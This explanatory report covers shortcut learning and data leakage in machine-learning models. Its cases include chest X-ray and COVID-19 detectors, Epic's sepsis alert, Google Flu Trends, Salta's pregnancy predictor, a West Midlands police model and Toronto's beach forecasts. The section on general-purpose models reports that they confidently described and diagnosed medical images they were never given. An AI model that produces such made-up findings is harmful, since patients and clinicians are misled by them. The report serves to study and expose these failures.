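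To estimate the possible damage, they added an artificial attribute to the data and varied its utility. At the utility levels in the table, a model that relied on such an attribute could lose about 0.2 AUC once the attribute stopped predicting the label. This is a worst-case estimate, and no actual skin-cancer model lost that much in the audit.

The method also works on other kinds of data. In 34,386 intensive care records, which developers might use to predict deaths, many of the possible shortcuts that were easiest to detect were missing values, such as an absent temperature reading. A network can learn from whether a value is missing, which may depend on how the ward works as well as on how ill the patient is.

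G-AUDIT can only assess recorded attributes, so it would miss a ruler unless someone had recorded which photographs contained one. The shortcuts it flags are only candidates and still need testing, because a network does not always use an available shortcut, and the dog detector did not. *Data AUDIT* (2023) did some of this testing for an earlier version of the method. It compared the method's warnings with the behaviour of hundreds of trained models and reports that the method reliably identified nearly invisible artefacts that had biased them.

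### General-purpose models and missing images

Each of the models so far was built for one task. Companies now also sell general-purpose models that answer questions about text and images, and often cite their scores on medical benchmarks. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six of these models on multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question briefly describes a patient and includes at least one image. The researchers compared the models' scores with and without the images.

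| Model | NEJM, with images | NEJM, text only | JAMA, with images | JAMA, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 84.8% | 74.9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 75.9% | 66.5% | 80.5% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 69.9% | 68.9% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 33.2% | 25.3% | 38.2% | 32.6% |

A model that answers correctly without the image may not have used a shortcut, because doctors can also diagnose many patients from a description. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Guessing would score 20%. GPT-5 scored 66% with the images. Without them, it scored 38%, and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about the same. GPT-4o scored only 3% without them, mostly because it declined to answer, as a doctor would want.

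GPT-5 seems to have relied on the answer options. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its score without images fell to 20%. Some questions asked little more than "What is the diagnosis?", so a familiar set of options may have helped the model recognise a question it had seen in training, or guess which answer the others were meant to resemble. Shuffling the original options had a smaller effect, lowering GPT-5's score from 66 correct answers to 56, a difference that could partly be chance.

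In another test, Gu and colleagues swapped the images in 40 questions for ones that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 81% to 48%. They take this as a sign that the models had learned to associate particular images with particular answers, but acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to interpret. The models still chose the new correct answer about half the time, so they were using the images to some extent.

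*Nature Medicine* published the stress tests in June 2026. In a post announcing them, Topol (2026) also names Claude 3.5 among the models tested.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about images in 20 categories, from medicine to general pictures, and gave them to models without the images. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. When asked to diagnose patients from missing scans and photographs, Gemini 3 Pro named a disease more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis.

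The researchers then ran four models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) on six benchmarks without the images. The models kept an average of 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with images. This ratio somewhat overstates the problem, because guessing also gets some answers right. On questions with four options, a model that scores 60% with images would keep 42% of that accuracy by guessing at random. But on every benchmark, each model scored more points without the images than it gained from seeing them.

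Their most direct demonstration used a small language model that cannot process images. They trained it on the questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, and tested it on the benchmark's held-out questions. It beat all the general-purpose models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned regularities in how the questions were written, and the held-out questions shared them.

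To find questions that a model can answer without the image, benchmark designers often tell the model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did markedly worse under that instruction than when it answered as though the image were there. The usual check would therefore miss some of these questions.

The study is a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, according to Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*. By October 2026, the developers of the models in both papers had released newer ones, whose scores with and without images could be quite different.

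The problem persists in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), which covers ten subject areas. For 46% of its questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. Some of those answers may be lucky guesses, since five models tried each question, so 46% is not the share of questions that need no image. The gain from seeing the image is more informative. It ranged from 1 to 77 percentage points across subject areas, so a single average score would be a poor measure of how well a model sees.

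### Counting errors in published research

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, keep a list of papers that report errors in scientific studies based on machine learning. In May 2024, the list contained 41 papers from 30 fields, which together identified 648 affected studies, according to Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. All the errors are forms of data leakage, broadly defined to include testing on the wrong population. The most basic error is having no separate test set.

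Twenty of the 41 papers give both the number of studies they reviewed and the number with errors. Together, they found errors in 560 of 1,014 studies (55%). The share varies greatly. One review of brain imaging found errors in 18 of 122 studies (15%), while a review of models that predict court decisions and other legal outcomes found them in 156 of 171 (91%). Without that legal review, the overall share falls to 48%. The other 21 papers do not give the number of studies they examined, so they contribute to the 648 but not to the estimated rate.

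The list includes a review of COVID-19 imaging models by Roberts and colleagues (2021), in which 16 of 62 studies (26%) had errors of this kind. That count probably understates the problems with these models, because a study can keep its test set properly separate and still take its positive and negative X-rays from different collections.

Leakage makes a study's score unreliable, but the model may still work in use. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed 12 papers on predicting civil wars to see how leakage had affected the results. They found errors in four, all of which had claimed that complex models beat logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. Once the errors were corrected, the complex models could still make predictions, but they did not do substantially better than logistic regression.

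Biologists have raised similar concerns about models that must work on new species, places or equipment. "Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis", published in *PLOS Biology* in 2026, argues that benchmarks should not be used to estimate how well a model will do in general. The University of Exeter's *Wildlife imaging shows that AI models aren’t as smart as we think* quotes the researchers' advice to test each model in its specific intended use. This argument is about method and does not include a count of how many models fail.

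### Why these figures do not give a failure rate

None of the figures above, including the 55% from the leakage reviews, measures the share of all models that score well on an internal test and then fail.

The main reason is selection. Researchers tend to audit models that look suspicious, and a dramatic failure makes a more interesting paper than a model that works as expected. DeGrave and colleagues chose COVID-19 detectors because they had noticed a serious flaw in the data. People who review a whole field may likewise choose one where they already suspect trouble. If $f$ is the true share of models that fail, and a failing model is $r$ times as likely as a sound one to end up in a published audit, the share of failures among audited models is

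$$\frac{rf}{rf + (1-f)}$$

Suppose failing models are $r$ times as likely as other models to appear in published audits. If 10% of all models fail and $r$ is 10, about 53% of the models in published audits will be failing ones. The share would be the same if 53% of all models fail and $r$ is 1. Nobody knows $r$, and the published audits would look the same in both cases.

Undetected errors make the figure too low. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that readers could not have found any of the civil-war errors without the code and data. If the 20 reviews caught only 70% of the affected studies, the true share among the studies they covered would be 79% instead of 55%. Researchers also have little incentive to look for errors. Thomas (2025), in *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored*, contrasts a model of enzymes that appeared in a prestigious journal and attracted 22,000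 views with the neglect of the painstaking work of checking such results.

The studies also define failure differently. Kapoor and Narayanan count an error in a study's method, Dawood and colleagues count a fall in accuracy within subgroups, and Asadi and colleagues count a correct answer given without the image. A model could fail by one of these standards and pass by the others.

The change in AUC from an internal to an external test varies too much for one typical figure to be of much use. Among the chest X-ray models, the pooled pneumonia detector lost 0.12 at Indiana, and the two networks that Ben Ahmed and colleagues trained lost 0.62 and 0.33. The best of the ten designs in the British benchmark gained 0.03 at Leeds and lost 0.04 in Granada. The size of the loss depended on how the researchers had assembled the training data and where they tested the model.

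To estimate a failure rate properly, researchers would first need a complete list of some defined group of models. Published studies are the easiest to list. *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers*, for example, found 110 studies of models similar to those that Dawood and colleagues examined. But a list of published models would include many that never reach a patient and omit many that are in use. Researchers would then have to draw a random sample of models from the list and test each one on data from the place where it is used, with the same definition of failure throughout. The resulting rate would apply to that group, with little reason to expect the same rate among, say, models that predict unsafe water.

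## Models that public bodies and hospitals adopted or considered on a stated score

An inflated score does more harm when a hospital, a health department or a police force acts on it. In five well-documented cases, a high score cited for a model later proved to be wrong or to mean much less than it seemed to. The causes differ, and only Google Flu Trends clearly relied on a feature that did not generalise.

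### Searches that followed the winter

In 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends, which used people's searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already collected this figure from doctors but took a week or two to publish it, so a good estimate from searches would have given health officials an earlier warning.

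In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009), Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues compared each of 50 million common searches with several years of CDC figures and built the model by combining the 45 that gave the best match. They tested it on weeks from 2007 and 2008 that they had kept back. Across nine regions, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures, where 1 is a perfect match in the pattern of rises and falls.

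Searches for a term can rise and fall with flu because ill people search for it, or only because people search for it every winter. Searches about high-school basketball were among the 100 best matches, although the final model left them out. In *The Parable of Google Flu*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) point out that the developers had 50 million candidate searches and only 1,152 data points to match them to, so some searches unrelated to flu were bound to fit well. They conclude that the first version of Google Flu Trends was detecting partly flu and partly winter. Testing on the held-out weeks could not reveal this, because flu came in winter in those weeks too.

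In spring 2009 a new flu virus, H1N1, spread outside the usual season, and Google's flu model largely missed it. Google revised the model, but from August 2011 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and in winter 2012–13 they reached more than double the CDC's figure. Lazer and colleagues found that even three-week-old CDC reports gave a better estimate of current flu levels.

Winter searches do not easily explain the later errors, since the estimates were too high nearly all year. Lazer and colleagues suspect that changes to Google's search engine were partly responsible. If Google starts suggesting flu-related searches to its users, for example, those searches can rise without any rise in flu, which would be a distribution shift. The researchers could not confirm their suspicion, partly because Google had not published the model's search terms.

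Correlation was also a poor choice of score, because it does not measure whether the estimates are the right size. A model whose estimates were double the true figure every week would have a perfect correlation of 1.

### Antibiotics as a sign of sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves a patient's chances of survival. In 2017 Epic, an American company whose software stores health records for more than 300 million patients, released a model that warns hospitals of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it over the next few years, according to *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools*, an essay on failed prediction models. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its documentation.

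Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on their hospital's patients. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays, about 7% of which involved sepsis. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of stays and caught a third of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

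One of the model's inputs was whether the patient had been given antibiotics. Doctors prescribe them when they suspect sepsis, so a warning that depends on the prescription comes after the doctor has acted. According to the essay, Epic counted these cases as successes when it evaluated the model, which is a form of data leakage. The essay slightly overstates this by saying that any patient on antibiotics already has a sepsis diagnosis, since doctors prescribe them for many other infections. But the prescription does show that someone has noticed a possible infection.

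Antibiotics probably indicate sepsis at every hospital, so this input should generalise. But like the ink marks that doctors drew around suspicious skin lesions, it can make a model accurate without telling the doctor anything new. Wong and colleagues therefore also counted the patients the model might have helped. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged 183 (7%) whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

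A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), supports this explanation. It found that predictions the model made before doctors began to respond to a suspected infection ranked patients about as well as guessing would. Leakage may not account for the whole gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's, because the two also defined sepsis and its starting time differently.

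Epic responded to the criticism in 2021, saying that hospitals use such tools within robust clinical procedures. A year later it stopped selling the one-size-fits-all model. Hospitals can fit the replacement to their own records, so these figures do not apply to it.

The essay also reports leakage in the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county adopted in 2016 to help decide which families social workers should investigate. The leakage again led to exaggerated claims about performance, and no one discovered it for two years.

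### Near-copies in the Salta test set

In April 2018 Juan Manuel Urtubey, the governor of the Argentine province of Salta, said on television that a system for preventing teenage pregnancy could name, five or six years in advance, a girl who was "86% predestined to have a teenage pregnancy". Argentina was debating whether to decriminalise abortion at the time, according to the AI Incident Database's *Argentinian City Government Deployed Teenage-Pregnancy Predictive Algorithm Using Invasive Demographic Data*. A few weeks earlier, Urtubey had told a Microsoft event that the province knew of almost 500 girls it had to seek out.

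Journalists connected his claims to a technical document that an employee of Microsoft Argentina had published online, with thanks to the province's Ministry of Early Childhood. LIAA, an artificial-intelligence laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires, examined the document's method in its critique *About the automatic prediction of teenage pregnancies* (2019) and found that the test was invalid.

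Far fewer of the girls in the data had been pregnant than had not, so the developer evened out the numbers with SMOTE, a standard technique that creates artificial examples of the rarer class by slightly varying real ones. This is legitimate if the developer sets the test data aside first and adds artificial examples only to the training data. In Salta the developer created the artificial examples before splitting the data at random, so near-copies of the same girl's record could end up in both the training and the test data.

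Suppose a survey covers 1,000 girls, of whom 100 have been pregnant. The developer makes eight near-copies of each of those 100 cases, which gives 900 cases in each class, and puts a random 20% of all the cases in the test set. For each pregnancy case in the test set, eight other cases come from the same girl. The chance that all eight are in the test set, leaving none in training, is $0.2^8$, or about one in 390,000. A model could therefore memorise the 100 girls, predict pregnancy only for anyone almost identical to one of them, and score close to 100%, yet miss nearly every pregnancy among girls outside the survey.

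LIAA concludes that nobody can know the system's true accuracy from this test. Even a valid score of 86% would not have meant what the governor said, because a flagged girl's chance of pregnancy also depends on the base rate. If 10% of girls became pregnant, and the system was right for 86% of those who did and 86% of those who did not, a flagged girl's chance would be 41%.

The survey could not have supported a forecast in any case. Teenagers answered questions about their lives at the time, such as how many people they lived with and whether they had hot water in the bathroom, and whether they were or had been pregnant. A forecast five or six years ahead needs information from five or six years before the pregnancy. Some of the answers might be consequences of the pregnancy, since a girl may move house or start living with more people after having a baby. According to LIAA, the system could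 at best detect whether a teenager was or had been pregnant.

LIAA also doubted the accuracy of the answers. Many families hide teenage pregnancies or end them in secret, and if some social groups do this more than others, a model will learn who reports pregnancies as well as who has them. Correcting the split would have fixed neither of these problems. Someone else had already pointed out the duplicated data on the web page where the developer published the system, so anyone could have found the fault once the method was public.

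### A police model with an error in its training data

The National Data Analytics Solution, a project funded by the Home Office (Britain's interior ministry) and led by West Midlands Police, built data tools for several police forces. Its Most Serious Violence model gave risk scores to people already named in police records, to predict who would commit a first serious violent offence with a gun or knife within the next 24 months.

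In November 2019 the National Data Analytics Solution told the force's ethics committee that its model was nearly ready for use. Its *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019) reported that 54 of every 100 people the model flagged in the West Midlands had gone on to commit such an offence, and 74 of every 100 in West Yorkshire. The project argued that errors would have little effect on individuals' rights, because officers would treat the scores only as supplementary information.

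The team trained the model on data from before 2014 and tested it on data from 2015 and 2016, which is a more demanding test than a random split. An outside reviewer had also examined the method and results and recommended trying other algorithms and a more even balance of cases in the training data. Neither the test nor the review revealed that the figures were wrong.

The team discovered the problem in early 2020, while preparing the model for use. In its March update to the committee, the National Data Analytics Solution (2020) reported a coding error in the definition of the training data. It added that the available data could not identify people before their first gun or knife offence "with any degree of precision". The update does not explain the error further, so it is unclear how it raised the scores, but nothing suggests that a non-generalising feature was the cause. WIRED reported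 in August 2020 that the corrected precision was between 9% and 19%.

The project then tried easier questions. In July the National Data Analytics Solution (2020) proposed predicting any serious violence, whether or not it was a first offence or involved a weapon, because this gave the highest precision. It acknowledged that many of the highest-scoring people had already had a lot of contact with the police, who had often tried to prevent them from committing violence. For comparison, it gave a base rate of 1.9% among about 400,000 people, or roughly 7,600 people.

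Comparing a model's score with the base rate shows how much better the model is than picking people at random. A UK government study of models for predicting serious violence plots each score beside that of a model with no skill. On the chosen measure, the no-skill model's score equals the base rate. But police officers do not pick people at random, so the West Midlands project also had to compare its model with the force's existing method.

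The modelling project compared the new model with a reconstruction of how Project Guardian, the force's programme against knife crime, chose people for intervention. The reconstruction picked 65 people in one month, of whom 24 (37%) committed serious violence within two years. The new model also rated 29 of the 65 as at elevated risk, and 13 of these (45%) committed serious violence. The modelling project took this as a sign that the model could help the force set priorities.

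The sample is too small to show that. The 95% interval for 13 out of 29 (45%) runs from about 28% to 62%, which includes the existing method's 37%. Among the 36 people the model did not pick out, 11 (31%) committed serious violence, and the difference between 31% and 45% could easily be chance. Concentrating on the 29 would also have given less attention to those 11, nearly half of the people the programme wanted to reach. The project called the results preliminary and noted that they came from a single snapshot of old data.

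West Midlands Police's *Ethics Committee* (2020) records that the committee had already asked for clearer figures, given as numbers of people, and wanted the project to work out why the first model had failed before starting on another. The project's reply shows why clearer figures were needed. It gave the recall of a separate model, which looks for modern slavery in police records, as 60.6%, and the share of true cases missed as 17.02%. Recall is the share of true cases a model finds, so this model must miss 39.4%, and the 17.02% must be a share of something else.

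For the violence model, the July paper gives the example of a list of 2,000 people at elevated risk, of whom at least 600 would commit serious violence within two years. In the committee's format, if exactly 600 did so, the police would have flagged 1,400 people who would not and missed about 7,000 of the 7,600 who would.

On 1 July 2020 the committee voted unanimously to advise rejecting the project. The minutes, in the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2020), give three reasons: the project team had not explained how the model would improve on existing decisions, why its accuracy was sufficient, or how the police would avoid injustice to young people. The committee had already raised these concerns more than once. It did not oppose such tools in general, since at the same meeting it supported the modern slavery model with minor amendments. In 2021 the National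 Data Analytics Solution (2021) presented a separate project on violent crime that contained no predictive modelling.

### Toronto's beaches

Toronto tests its beach water for *E. coli* every day in summer, but laboratory results usually take 24 hours, according to the City of Toronto's *Understanding Beach Water Quality*. The city's health department had therefore used the previous day's sample to decide whether a beach was safe. In June 2022 it began a trial of a model that predicts the same day's water quality from data such as rainfall, temperature and wind direction. The trial took place at the city's two most polluted beaches, Sunnyside and Marie Curtis.

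The model came from Cann Forecast, a company in Montreal. The Information's *Toronto Tapped Artificial Intelligence to Warn Swimmers. The Experiment Failed* (2022), the most detailed account of the trial, quotes the company's website, which advertised advisories that were "90% accurate on average". The essay that discusses Epic's model gives the claim as over 90%. Neither says which beaches the figure covered or how the company measured it. If beaches are mostly clean, a model can be 90% accurate on average and still miss the unsafe days, as the "always safe" rule does for a town's water. The city awarded the C$30,000 contract without competition because it believed no other company sold such a model.

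The Information compared the model's predictions with the summer's laboratory results. Sunnyside had 50 unsafe days and 44 safe ones. The model identified 19 of the unsafe days, so the beach was open on the other 31. Using the previous day's samples would have missed 23. Across both beaches, the model wrongly predicted safe water 46 times. The eight-day difference between the two methods at Sunnyside could be partly luck, but a model that misses 62% of a beach's unsafe days does little to keep swimmers out of dirty water. The health department confirmed the analysis for Sunnyside.

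Within weeks, Isabel Fleisher, who worked for the water-quality group Swim Drink Fish, noticed that the city was listing Sunnyside as safe on days when its own tests found high levels of bacteria. She kept a spreadsheet of the mistakes and had counted 30 by August, the Toronto Star's *Safe for swimming?* (2022) reported. In one case, Marie Curtis was open when its *E. coli* count was nearly four and a half times the city's limit.

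The health department replied that nobody expected the model to be 100% accurate and that it was a significant improvement on the old method. It also said that staff reviewed the forecasts and made the final decisions. Yet the flags posted at the two beaches never differed from the model's predictions. According to the essay, officials never checked the model's performance over the summer. Fleisher's account differs slightly. She says the manager in charge told her in mid-July that the department knew about the errors, in which case it kept using the model despite them.

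Nobody has established why the model did so badly. Five days after the Star's article, officials found that the model had been receiving faulty weather data for Sunnyside. They corrected the data too late to affect the overall results of the trial, and it is unclear how many of the errors the faulty data caused. The model may also have been poor at predicting unsafe days even with correct data, or the 90% may have come from cleaner beaches. It may have relied on a shortcut, but there is no direct evidence of this. To separate these explanations, someone would have to rerun the model with the right weather data and compare its predictions with the same laboratory results.

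### Similar cases from 2025 and 2026

A second beach model in Ontario shows how a score can mislead even when the test data are sound. The Windsor-Essex County Health Unit built the model from water samples taken between 2014 and 2024 and tested it at four beaches in summer 2025. The unit compared the model's predictions of low, moderate or high risk with three levels of *E. coli*: safe, high enough for a warning, and high enough to close the beach. The unit's *2025 Predictive Modeling Program Evaluation* (2026) reports that 93% of predictions had "optimal or moderate" validity.

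Of the 55 predictions, 21 (38%) matched the measured level. Another 30 counted as moderately valid because they were somewhat too high or too low, and four counted as poor. Under the health unit's published criteria, a prediction counts as poor only if it was high risk for safe water or low risk for water that required a closure. A forecast of "moderate" every day would therefore have scored 100%. The criteria also do not mention low-risk predictions on days that called for a warning, although this mistake is the most likely to send people into polluted water unknowingly.

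The rest of the evaluation is more informative. The health unit tested the model prospectively and published the counts. Of the 30 moderately valid predictions, only five underestimated the risk, so most erred on the side of caution. The unit also gave its regular water tests priority over the model when deciding whether to close a beach. But its conclusion that the model showed "strong validity" still relies heavily on the 93%.

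Avon and Somerset Police, in south-west England, built two models to identify children at risk of sexual and criminal exploitation. The models failed after losing some of their inputs. They had used police records and Bristol City Council data on matters such as school absence and housing. When the force wanted to cover the areas of five councils, it could not get matching data from the other four, so it stopped using Bristol's and relied on police records alone (Wilding and Burgess, *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*).

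Staff in Bristol noticed that children they knew to be vulnerable were missing from the results. One wrote that recent victims of sexual offences were scoring lower than burglars. The council had stopped using both models by June 2023. An independent review for the council could not test them because nobody could find the source code or a list of the variables. The former head of the Bristol team says staff never relied on the scores, which mostly matched what they already knew. No accuracy figure for either model is public, so the claim that their quality declined rests on staff reports.

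Wilding and Burgess obtained performance data for 13 of the force's other models and had the auditing company Eticas examine them. Most had low precision. For more than three years, fewer than one in ten of the people one model flagged as likely burglars went on to commit a burglary, although the police say they never used that model. Low precision alone does not show that a model is useless, since 10% would be impressive if only one person in 1,000 committed burglary. A model that the force does use, to predict reoffending, was right for three quarters of the people it flagged but found only a third of those who offended, so quoting either figure without the other would be misleading.

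The table lists the claim, the later findings and the cause for each case.

| Model | Score claimed and how obtained | What came to light later | Cause | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | Correlation of 0.97 with CDC figures on held-out weeks | Largely missed H1N1 in spring 2009; too high in 100 of 108 weeks from August 2011 | Non-generalising seasonal searches at first; later, probably a distribution shift | Google in 2009; later, outside researchers |
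| Epic's sepsis model | AUC of 0.76–0.83 in the developer's own evaluation | AUC of 0.63 at Michigan; 88% of alerts were false | Data leakage through antibiotics, and perhaps different definitions of sepsis | University of Michigan researchers |
| Salta pregnancy system | "86%", apparently from a test set containing near-copies of training cases | True accuracy unknown | Data leakage, and a survey that could not support a forecast | LIAA and a commenter online |
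| Most Serious Violence | 54 and 74 correct per 100 people flagged, on later-period data | Project withdrew the figures; WIRED reported 9–19% | Coding error in the definition of the training data | The project's own team |
| Toronto beaches | 90% "on average", method not stated | Missed 31 of 50 unsafe days at Sunnyside | Not established; faulty weather data contributed to an unknown extent | A member of a water-quality group |
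| Windsor-Essex beaches | 93% "optimal or moderate" validity in summer 2025 | 38% of predictions matched the measured level | Lenient scoring criteria | The health unit published the counts itself |
| Bristol child exploitation models | No public figure | Staff found that vulnerable children were missing from the results | Loss of the council's data | Council staff |

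## How much a known failure should lower confidence in another model's score

When a supplier proposes a model because of its high test score, someone may object that the pneumonia detector scored well too. The objection is stronger if the new model is likely to have the same kind of fault, and weaker if the supplier has evidence that would have exposed such a fault.

### Two explanations for the same score

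A model can get a high internal score by relying mainly on features that hold in use or mainly on features that do not. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this kind of problem with emeralds. Every emerald examined so far is green, which supports the claim that emeralds are green. But the same observations fit the claim that emeralds are "grue", Goodman's word for things that are green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. The two claims imply different colours for the first emerald examined after that date.

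*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) applies the riddle to test scores. A model that does well on legal questions may be good at legal reasoning, or only at answering questions about a text it has been given, or at recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. All three descriptions fit the scored questions, but they lead to different expectations about a request that requires searching for current law. More questions of the same narrow kind may not help to choose between them.

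Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, shows how far a piece of evidence should shift belief between two explanations. Let $G$ mean that a model relies on features that hold in use, and $N$ that it relies on non-generalising ones. After evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(N \mid E)}{P(G \mid E)} = \frac{P(N)}{P(G)} \times \frac{P(E \mid N)}{P(E \mid G)}$$

The last fraction compares how likely the evidence is under each explanation. If it is close to 1, the evidence should change our confidence in either explanation very little, however impressive it looks.

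Nobody knows how common models that rely on non-generalising features are, so these figures are illustrative. Imagine 1,000 proposed models, of which 300 rely on such features. Suppose 95% of those 300 get a high internal score, compared with 90% of the other 700, because those features help on the internal test. Suppose 15% of the models that rely on them do well on an external test, compared with 85% of the others. The table counts the models that remain after each result.

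| Evidence so far | Non-generalising features | Features that hold | Share with non-generalising features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| High internal score | 285 | 630 | 31% |
| High internal score and good external result | 43 | 536 | 7% |
| The same, but the external site shares the misleading feature | 228 | 536 | 30% |

The internal score barely changes the estimate, while the good external result cuts it to about a quarter. A bad external result would have raised the estimate to 72%, but would not have proved the fault, because accuracy can also fall for harmless reasons, such as slightly harder cases.

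The last row assumes that the misleading feature also works at the new site, so 80% of the models relying on it pass the external test. This can easily happen. In the COVID-19 studies, the position of the patient's shoulders differed between positive and negative X-rays in both data sets. If a buyer thinks there is an even chance that the feature works at the new site, a good result lowers the estimate only to 20%. A small external test is also weak evidence. If 40% of the models with non-generalising features would pass it by luck, and 30% of the sound ones would fail, a pass lowers the estimate to 21%.

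The internal score is still useful for ruling out models that learned nothing. Suppose the original group also included 250 such models, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a high score. The share of models with features that hold would then rise from 56% before the internal test to 69% after it, because nearly all the useless models would fail. The ratio between the other two types would barely change.

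Real models can fall between these two types. The pooled pneumonia model could recognise hospitals, but it had apparently also learned something about pneumonia. The 7% is not a measured risk, and the calculation is most useful for showing which evidence can change the estimate.

### When an earlier failure bears on a new model

An earlier failure affects this calculation through the starting estimate. Someone who chose 30% because they knew about the pneumonia detector has already accounted for that failure and should not count it again.

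Even a failure in an unrelated field gives some reason not to put the chance of a similar failure near zero. Geirhos and colleagues argue that many failures of neural networks are connected, because training rewards any rule that works on the data. They describe the same thing in animals, with rats that seemed to navigate a maze by telling colours apart, although rats have very poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and the ability vanished once the researchers controlled for smell. But researchers publish striking failures more readily than uneventful successes, so a single published case is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

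A failure is much stronger evidence when the new model shares its cause. Let $s$ be the chance that the new model has inherited the same fault. If it has not, the original 30% still applies, so the new starting estimate is

$$s + (1-s) \times 0.30$$

If $s$ is 10%, the estimate rises to 37%, then falls to 10% after a high internal score and a good external result. If $s$ is 60%, the estimate rises to 72%, and the same two results reduce it only to 32%. A buyer with good reason to suspect a particular fault therefore needs stronger evidence than one who has only heard that such faults exist.

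A known failure should lower confidence in another model's score if the developers of both models collected and used their data in similar ways. A new X-ray model may have little in common with the pneumonia detector if its images all come from one department with one type of machine. A model for predicting unsafe water may be more like the pneumonia detector if its developer pooled samples from several stations and the share of bad samples varied widely between them. The pneumonia detector could use the hospital as a shortcut only because pneumonia rates differed between hospitals and the model could recognise which hospital an image came from. A buyer can check for both conditions by asking how often the label occurs at each source and how accurately a model trained to identify the source does so.

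Labels can also carry a fault from one model to another. Another developer who used Mount Sinai's labelling software on entirely different images could still inherit its broad definition of pneumonia. Shared data can spread a fault to even more models. Many COVID-19 detectors drew their positive and negative images from different collections, so evidence that one had recognised which collection an image came from was a good reason to suspect the rest.

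A shared training pipeline (the code, settings and network design that turn data into a model) also matters, but how much depends on the type of fault. D'Amour and colleagues point out that when the best rule for the collected data has to use a misleading feature, identically trained models should all show the same defect. When many different rules fit the data equally well, another model from the same pipeline may behave quite differently. Retraining the failed model several times can help show which case applies. If every copy fails in the same way, $s$ should be high for a new model built on similar data. If only some do, the earlier failure is weaker evidence against the new model, but its developer also can't rely on the success of another model from the same pipeline.

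Both suppliers and critics can misuse an earlier failure. A shortcut could produce either the pneumonia detector's AUC of 0.93 or a new model's 0.97, so a supplier cannot dismiss the earlier failure by pointing to the higher score. In the experiment that moved pneumonia cases between hospitals, the model with the highest internal score did worst at Indiana. The extra 0.04 might come from a better model or a more useful shortcut, and the internal test cannot distinguish them.

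One model's failure does not justify rejecting every score. In the calculation, rejecting them all means starting at 100%, and no test result could then change the estimate. Some scores have also held up. When Harkness and colleagues tested ten COVID-19 designs at Leeds, each design's AUC was within 0.03 of its internal figure. Internal scores also provide some useful information, including a rough ranking of models whose scores differ widely on the same test.

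### When a score is too good

A very high score can be evidence against a model. In the worked example with two features, no rule based on the core feature alone could score more than 80%, so anyone who knew that limit could tell that a model scoring 95% was using something else.

In practice people can only estimate such a limit. Suppose experts think sound features could support an accuracy of about 80%, and a supplier reports 95%. Suppose also, for illustration, that a sound model has a 2% chance of scoring so high, since the experts may be wrong, and a model with non-generalising features has a 30% chance. A buyer who initially saw a 30% chance that the model relied on non-generalising features would then raise that estimate to 87%. Data leakage could produce the same score, so the buyer would have to investigate that as well.

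Whether a score is suspicious therefore depends on the task. Freiesleben and Zezulka mention in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) that current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. That is believable, because the image contains what a reader needs to identify the digit. A near-perfect score for detecting COVID-19 on X-rays is much harder to believe, because some infected patients have normal X-rays. A network might detect signs that radiologists miss, but its developer would have to demonstrate this.

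Predictions about people's lives call for particular caution. Freiesleben and Zezulka examine the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, in which researchers submitted 160 models to predict how 15-year-olds and their families were doing. The data came from a survey that had followed more than 4,200 families for 15 years. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average, the best score was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for whether someone in the household had been laid off.

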